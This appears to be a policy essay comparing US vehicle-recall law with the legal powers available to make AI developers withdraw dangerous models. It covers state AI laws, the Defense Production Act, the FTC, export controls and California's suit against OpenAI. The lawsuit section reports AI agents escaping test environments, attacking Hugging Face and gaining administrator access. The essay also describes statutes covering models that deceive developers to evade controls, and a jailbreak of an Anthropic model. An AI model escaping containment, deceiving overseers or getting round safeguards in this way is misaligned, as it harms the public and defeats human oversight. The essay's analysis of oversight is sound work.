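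A manufacturer can refuse a final order and make the government prove its case in federal court, which hears the evidence afresh. The government sued GM in 1983 over about 1.1 million compact cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked under braking, and lost on appeal in 1988. During such a case, NHTSA can order the manufacturer to send owners a provisional notice stating that the agency has found a defect and the company disputes it. This seems a sensible way to handle a long dispute, and the CPSC could have used something like it against Amazon. Civil penalties can reach $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation.

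NHTSA has no quick way to get dangerous cars off the road. It can urge owners to stop driving them but can't order them to, and it has nothing like the FDA's stop order for medical devices. In 2014 the Obama administration asked Congress to let NHTSA act at once against an "imminent hazard". Congress left the power out of the transport law it passed the next year.

### What makes a defect a safety defect

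The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022) chapter defines safety-related defects broadly. They include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials that exposes the public to an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The statute doesn't specify how many accidents or injuries make a risk unreasonable, so the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had to work out much of the meaning in a series of cases against GM.

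The first case, in 1975, concerned wheels that had broken on GM pickup trucks, often because owners had loaded the trucks with heavy camper bodies. GM blamed the owners. The court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. Failures from reasonably foreseeable misuse counted, but ordinary wear in an ageing part did not. Two years later, in a case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, GM argued that few people were likely to get hurt. The court ruled that a defect that could start a sudden fire was related to safety if it was certain that some such fires would happen, and that the government did not have to wait for injuries.

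NHTSA doesn't need to show that every vehicle will fail, or that most have hurt someone. It can weigh a low failure rate against how severe a failure would be. In September 2023 it made an initial decision that about 52 million airbag inflators, mostly from the supplier ARC Automotive, were defective, although it knew of fewer than ten that had burst. A burst inflator throws metal at the driver's face and neck. ARC, which had refused to recall the inflators, argued that the bursts resulted from isolated manufacturing errors. More than a year later NHTSA had still not made a final decision.

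The case GM won in 1988 shows the limits of this approach. The government relied heavily on drivers' complaints that their cars had skidded, but any car can skid, and the courts were not convinced that a defect was responsible. A defect is harder to prove when the complaint is about how a whole system performs and nobody can point to a broken part, as is usually the case with software.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

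Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 111, drivers had switched off Autosteer by accident, and in 145 the car left a slippery road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) identifies at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

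NHTSA had to show that Autopilot was at fault and not just inattentive drivers. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the evidence. NHTSA could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds before impact. These drivers had passed the car's attention checks, so the checks were too weak. Rival systems kept helping after a driver adjusted the steering, whereas Autosteer resisted the adjustment and then switched itself off. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. The comparison with rivals is good evidence because it shows that a safer design was available. It would have been harder to make if every manufacturer had used the same weak checks.

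On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed its recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla in the United States. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, records that Tesla was recalling them voluntarily "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The remedy was a free over-the-air update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

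This was one of the most successful recalls ever by the usual measure, the share of vehicles repaired. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 vehicles repaired as of the first quarter of 2024, or about 90 percent, and 2,007,492 as of the end of 2025, or nearly 99 percent. For a recall that requires a visit to a dealer, three-quarters is a good result.

But in April 2024, on the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a new one into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in vehicles that already had the update, and reports that the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

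Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since it may have prevented many others. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how often Teslas crashed per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, and even Tesla doesn't have complete figures. Tesla mostly receives reports of crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that police record. The quarterly figures measure how many cars received the software, which is much easier to count. Similarly, a developer that patches a jailbreak knows that the patch is running on its servers, but it may never see the prompts that still get through.

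NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left some later updates out of the recall, although they seemed to address the same concerns. It had raised a similar issue in October 2021, when it asked Tesla why it had sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights without filing a recall. A company's legal duties are the same however it delivers the repair. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" anachronistic for a software update, and it does sound outdated when owners don't have to take the car anywhere. But a recall produces a public description of the defect, a notice to owners and a series of progress figures. When a company fixes a defect without a recall, outsiders get none of this information and can't easily check the work.

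### Cruise and the loss of a permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, with immediate effect, after concluding that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise did not at first show it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. The federal recall of 950 cars followed on 7 November. Its remedy was new software that would keep a car stationary after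 a crash like this one.

The state could move faster because driverless cars need a permit to use public roads in California, and the DMV can suspend that permit if it thinks the cars are unsafe. It did not have to prove a defect in court first, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get back on the road. No federal agency licenses new cars this way. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so NHTSA has no permit to suspend and has to build a case.

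A suspension does much less for people who already own the product. It stops the company from operating but doesn't make it repair anything, notify anyone or give refunds. That hardly mattered with Cruise, which ran its own cars, but it would have mattered a great deal to two million Tesla owners. A regulator also can't suspend a permit the company never needed. Tesla didn't need a driverless permit for Autopilot because a human was legally the driver.

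The recall did not restore Cruise's driverless permits, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Earlier that year, Cruise had agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. Its lack of candour probably hurt the company more than the software fault, for which it had an update within weeks.

### Waymo's repeated repairs

Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so a Waymo recall is even closer to changing a hosted model than Tesla's was. There are no other owners to persuade, and no driver can reverse the update. In the spring of 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It had no full repair yet, so it restricted where the cars could go in bad weather and updated their maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected vehicle had received this interim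 remedy. A developer that disables one capability of a model while it looks for a better fix would be doing much the same. In its reply, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the final remedy and reminded it to submit a draft of its letter to owners, although Waymo was the only owner.

The repairs have been less dependable. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they would stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all of them had the new software when Waymo filed the report. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, adds that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

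Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June. A summary of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), says freeway driving resumed on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July.

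On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV explained that the incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after the company had taken corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

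The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two more federal recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand at intersections, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair.

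These incidents are a small part of Waymo's record. The company says its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per mile was falling. If Waymo's figure is right, taking its cars off the road could put some passengers in more danger. The DMV restricted only the freeway driving it was concerned about, which seems a better response than its earlier total suspension of Cruise.

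The DMV also asked for evidence that a recall report does not normally contain. Before its cars return to freeways, Waymo must demonstrate that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Showing that it has installed another update will not be enough. A few weeks of ordinary driving without incident would prove very little, because Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for about four months after the June repair when the DMV intervened.

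## What American law lets a notified government require of an AI developer

State AI laws would let officials read a report about the weapons-capable model, and seek a fine if the developer failed to send a required one. It is doubtful that the developer had to send one, because these laws mostly require reports of harm that has already happened. Federal officials would have to adapt laws about defence production, consumer protection or foreign threats, which work better for demanding information than for stopping anything. The exception is export control law, which was the basis of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A state attorney general could also ask a judge for an order, as California is now doing in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

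### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

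The definition of an incident decides how much these deadlines matter. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

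A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

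The ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon could easily be a catastrophic risk under this definition. But the developer has to report only the harm that comes from such a risk, and nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, since it applies only once one of the four incidents has occurred. A toaster manufacturer, by contrast, must report a dangerous defect even if it hasn't yet caused a fire.

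It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident. No deaths or injuries have come to light, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground is deception, and whether it applies depends on what the agents hid from OpenAI and how much more dangerous this showed them to be.

Developers must disclose some capability findings in other ways. When a large developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. So California would probably learn of the weapons capability if the developer found it before release. In the example, an outside evaluator found it months after release, so neither duty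 clearly applies. The evaluator could use the state's reporting channel for the public, but that channel is also for critical safety incidents, and the office does not have to read the public's reports.

The office must review developers' reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary without names. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, grants no power to demand more evidence or order a developer to do anything. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

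The closest SB 53 comes to requiring a developer to withdraw a model is its rule that large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they will handle catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to withdraw any model that crosses a certain threshold, it would break the law by leaving such a model online. But the developer decides what to promise and can change it later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

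The California legislature meant SB 53 to be modest. A State Assembly committee analysis describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gap. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident or, as in California, 24 hours if it poses imminent danger. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call the shorter 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law.

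The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion, as a carmaker can. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. The maximums in the original version were ten times as high.

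That original version, which the legislature passed in 2025, also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have relied on that ban to seek a model's withdrawal. The final act repealed the earlier text and replaced it with text that has no such ban.

One provision does look like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. The new office can act, after notice and a hearing, against a company that files nothing or files false information. On the face of the act, it can't refuse a statement because the model is dangerous, so it lacks the kind of power California's DMV used to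 suspend Cruise. The office can decide what else the statement must contain, and it might use this power to ask about safety.

Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315, but Perez found no state AI statute that includes a power to halt a system.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make private companies produce what the military needed. It has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" to cover many other emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the act as the most promising of the federal laws that might apply to frontier models.

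The Defense Production Act doesn't require anyone to report anything until the government asks. Section 705 allows the government to ask "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and President Biden seems to have relied on it in 2023 when he ordered developers to hand over their test results. The Commerce Department had begun collecting them by late January 2024. It had previously used section 705 mostly for one-off surveys of defence industries, and its last survey of artificial intelligence was in 1994.

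Critics of Biden's order objected that the Act was about producing things, not restricting them. The Institute thought this argument was weak, but it considered an open-ended reporting duty unusual. No court had decided the question when President Trump rescinded the order.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more sceptical. They found no part of the Act that clearly lets the president force developers to submit models for vetting before release. They may not disagree with the Institute very much, because a demand for test results is a demand for business records, whereas vetting requires access to the product. If someone told the government about the weapons capability, officials could probably use section 705 to get the developer's own evaluations. They would have a harder time getting the model with its safeguards removed, which they would need to check those evaluations.

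To stop a model, the government would have to stretch a different part of the Act, Title I, which lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The Institute suggests that the government could in theory give scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. A hosted model can't run without chips, so an order that diverted enough of them would take it offline.

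Nobody has used the Defense Production Act to divert chips from an AI developer because its model is dangerous. The government has not allocated resources under the Act since the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic agencies used the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made. A judge would probably notice that an order to divert chips had little to do with supplying whoever received them. The Act's 2019 renewal also ran only until September 2025, so an order today would depend on Congress having extended the relevant powers.

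### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, so the FTC can act before anyone is injured. It can also pursue a company whose product gives criminals the means to deceive people.

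A developer has no duty to tell the FTC about a dangerous capability, but the agency can find out by compelling companies to answer questions for an industry study, without accusing them of anything. If it then brings a case, it ordinarily holds a trial inside the agency, much like the CPSC's. It can also ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction.

Unlike most federal agencies, the FTC has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and some of the pictures. The FTC has reached similar settlements with several other companies that built models from data they should not have had.

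These are weak precedents for our case. The FTC objected to how a company got its data, and did not need to show that the model itself could hurt anyone. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a little closer, because it concerned what a system did. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. But the settlement bound Rite Aid, not the companies that had made the system.

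The FTC would have to argue that releasing the weapons-capable model, or leaving it online, was unfair, even though the likely victims of a biological attack are mostly not the developer's customers. The agency would also have to weigh a small chance of mass death against everyday benefits to millions of users, which it has little experience of doing. The Institute reports that commentators think the FTC's power would be an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development. The agency's case would be much easier if the developer had told the public that its safeguards worked, because that would be deception, which the FTC deals with routinely.

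### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Institute counts the act as the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976.

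The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid an American developer to sell access to a model abroad until it passed a safety evaluation. But he could not easily use the Act to protect Americans from an American model with American users. The Act also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and courts have not settled whether model weights count. Its main use in AI has been indirect: Biden's 2023 order relied on it when telling the Commerce Department to make cloud-computing companies identify their foreign customers, and Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024.

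An emergency order that formally covers only foreigners might well cut off Americans too. The June 2026 export-control directive formally covered access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. But Ball and Frazier think courts would reject this Act as a basis for a general review of American companies' models, and there seems little reason to expect a judge to accept it as a basis for a shutdown.

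The Institute rejected the Communications Act of 1934 for the same reason. In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) allows the president to shut down devices that emit certain radio frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Someone could argue that this describes the computers in a data centre. The Institute found that no president had ever used the section, and thought one was unlikely to use it for AI.

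### Voluntary arrangements

Because these powers are so poorly suited to AI models, the federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests new models that companies choose to share. Ball and Frazier want companies to hand over any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before release. They expect companies to agree, partly to avoid blame if hackers misuse a model that skipped federal testing, and partly to keep Congress from requiring the tests.

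CAISI can't order a developer to do anything about what it finds. Under this proposal it would instead warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government and private computer systems. If CISA's director concluded that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use a federal response fund to find and fix weaknesses in vulnerable organisations. The government's strongest response to a dangerous model would therefore be to help the potential victims. This is useful against hacking, because defenders can repair their software if they have a few weeks' notice, but it would help much less against a biological weapon.

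President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for federal oversight of advanced models. Just Security quotes one assessment that the order took the right approach but did not go far enough, because it did not bind anyone. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic, which gave companies such as OpenAI a reason to treat later requests as more than voluntary.

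The government could also set conditions as a customer. The Institute suggests a clause in federal contracts barring contractors from publishing an advanced model until someone has reviewed it and found it safe. Courts generally allow such conditions if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. A company could avoid the clause by giving up federal work.

On 5 June, however, a presidential memorandum on national security told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or materially change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A military understandably doesn't want a supplier switching off its software, but this requirement could also slow down a developer that finds a dangerous capability and wants to withdraw the model quickly.

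On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The government therefore couldn't use the accord to compel a company that ignored its auditor. An auditor could still be a useful source of notifications, since it would see evidence that regulators can't currently demand.

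Public promises can also become legally enforceable through deception claims. If a company tells customers it tests models in secure conditions but doesn't, a state can sue it for deceiving them. This kind of claim is a large part of California's case against OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law lets the state act against something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

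Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could break out of, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The company had meanwhile assured the public that it tested models under strict control. He also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases and, in a separate attack, gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

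According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still alarming, and the public might not have learned it without an investigation.

The state also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. Bonta's office served a subpoena in the autumn, and according to the complaint, OpenAI produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. A state can enforce a subpoena in court, but that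 takes time. Four months after the attack, California still lacked facts that a regulator with access to the models and records might have had in weeks.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state will presumably argue for counting misleading statements too, which could make the total far larger. The injunction to change OpenAI's practices matters more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.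 Those measures concern how OpenAI tests models and would not take a released model away from its users.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the company had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

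A state could bring a similar case over the weapons-capable model and ask for its withdrawal. The nuisance claim would probably matter most. Fraud would be hard to prove if the developer had been honest about what the model could do, so that claim is strongest against companies that have made reassuring statements. To decide the nuisance claim, the court would have to weigh the danger against the value of the conduct. California argues that unsafe testing has little social value compared with the harm it might cause. That argument is harder to accept about a model that hospitals and businesses depend on. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, but would want good evidence for an order that affected so many people, and the state might have to get much of that evidence from the developer.

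Other states are trying the same approach. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint asking a court to stop certain OpenAI practices and abate "a dangerous public nuisance". At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. If several of these cases succeed, judges in different states could order different changes to the same model.

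### The existing laws and the six parts of a recall power

The table compares these laws and arrangements, except export controls, with the six parts of a recall power. "None" means the law contains no such provision for a dangerous model.

| Law or arrangement | Duty to report | Power to investigate | Test for danger | Order to stop supply | Remedy for users | Check on corrective work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
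| California's SB 53 | Listed incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours | None for the office that receives reports | Only for deciding what to report | None | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same incidents, within 72 or 24 hours | Review of reports; the office can ask for more in disclosure statements | Only for deciding what to report | None based on danger; a developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | None | None |
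| Defense Production Act | Only when the government asks | Records and test results; access to the model is doubtful | "National defense", with no test for models | Only by stretching the power to allocate resources | None | None |
| FTC Act | None | Compulsory industry studies and investigations | Likely substantial injury that consumers can't avoid and benefits don't outweigh | After an agency trial, or from a court | Refunds in some cases | Outside audits under some settlements |
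| Emergency economic powers | Only when the government asks | Foreign transactions | A threat largely from abroad | Foreign transactions only | None | None |
| June 2026 order, CAISI testing and September accord | None that binds | Only with the company's consent | None that binds | None | None | Outside auditors, with no legal force |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | None | Subpoenas, which a court can enforce | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent conduct, or harm to a community | Court injunction | Return of money gained unfairly | The court can enforce its own order |

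## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to stop two AI models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce barred it from giving any foreign national access to them without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within five hours. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made promises to the government. The order was very effective at stopping the models, but Commerce published no standard for when it would issue such an order, and many lawyers doubt that letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it.

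### Release, warning and shutdown

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic well before June. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. In April Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to a dozen American technology and finance companies so that they could find flaws in their software before hackers did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

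The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon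 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company tried to dissuade them. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, while Anthropic's older models stayed online.

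### How a model can be exported without leaving the country

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers, but it had never used one this broadly.

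The letter rested on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first is a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including those from close allies, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

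When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. For example, a company that gives controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in Texas has legally exported them to Brazil. The rule does not apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

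The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could have tried to block users by location, but that would not have separated a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco from an American colleague in the same office. The R Street Institute notes that people sign up with an email address and are not asked for their nationality. Many people also use the models through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the order could also cover this indirect use by foreign staff.

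Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have suited Anthropic politically. That is possible, but it's hard to see what else the company could safely have done in one evening under threat of criminal penalties.

The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a hosted model has received any technology. Users see the model's answers but never its weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

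Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model a release of the model.

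Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that individual answers count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop an item that export law already covers. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any covered item that the answers would be needed to develop. Commerce might have had an easier case if model weights were on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration wrote a rule to add them, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

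The government has a respectable case. The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that these controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a weaker one for thinking Congress had granted this one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. The order was easier to defend as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since giving someone the weights probably is a release.

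Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made it harder to get a ruling.

### Where the two sides disagree

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had revealed only a small number of minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from 30 June, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration took a graver view. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was bound to be serious, according to Tom's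 Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

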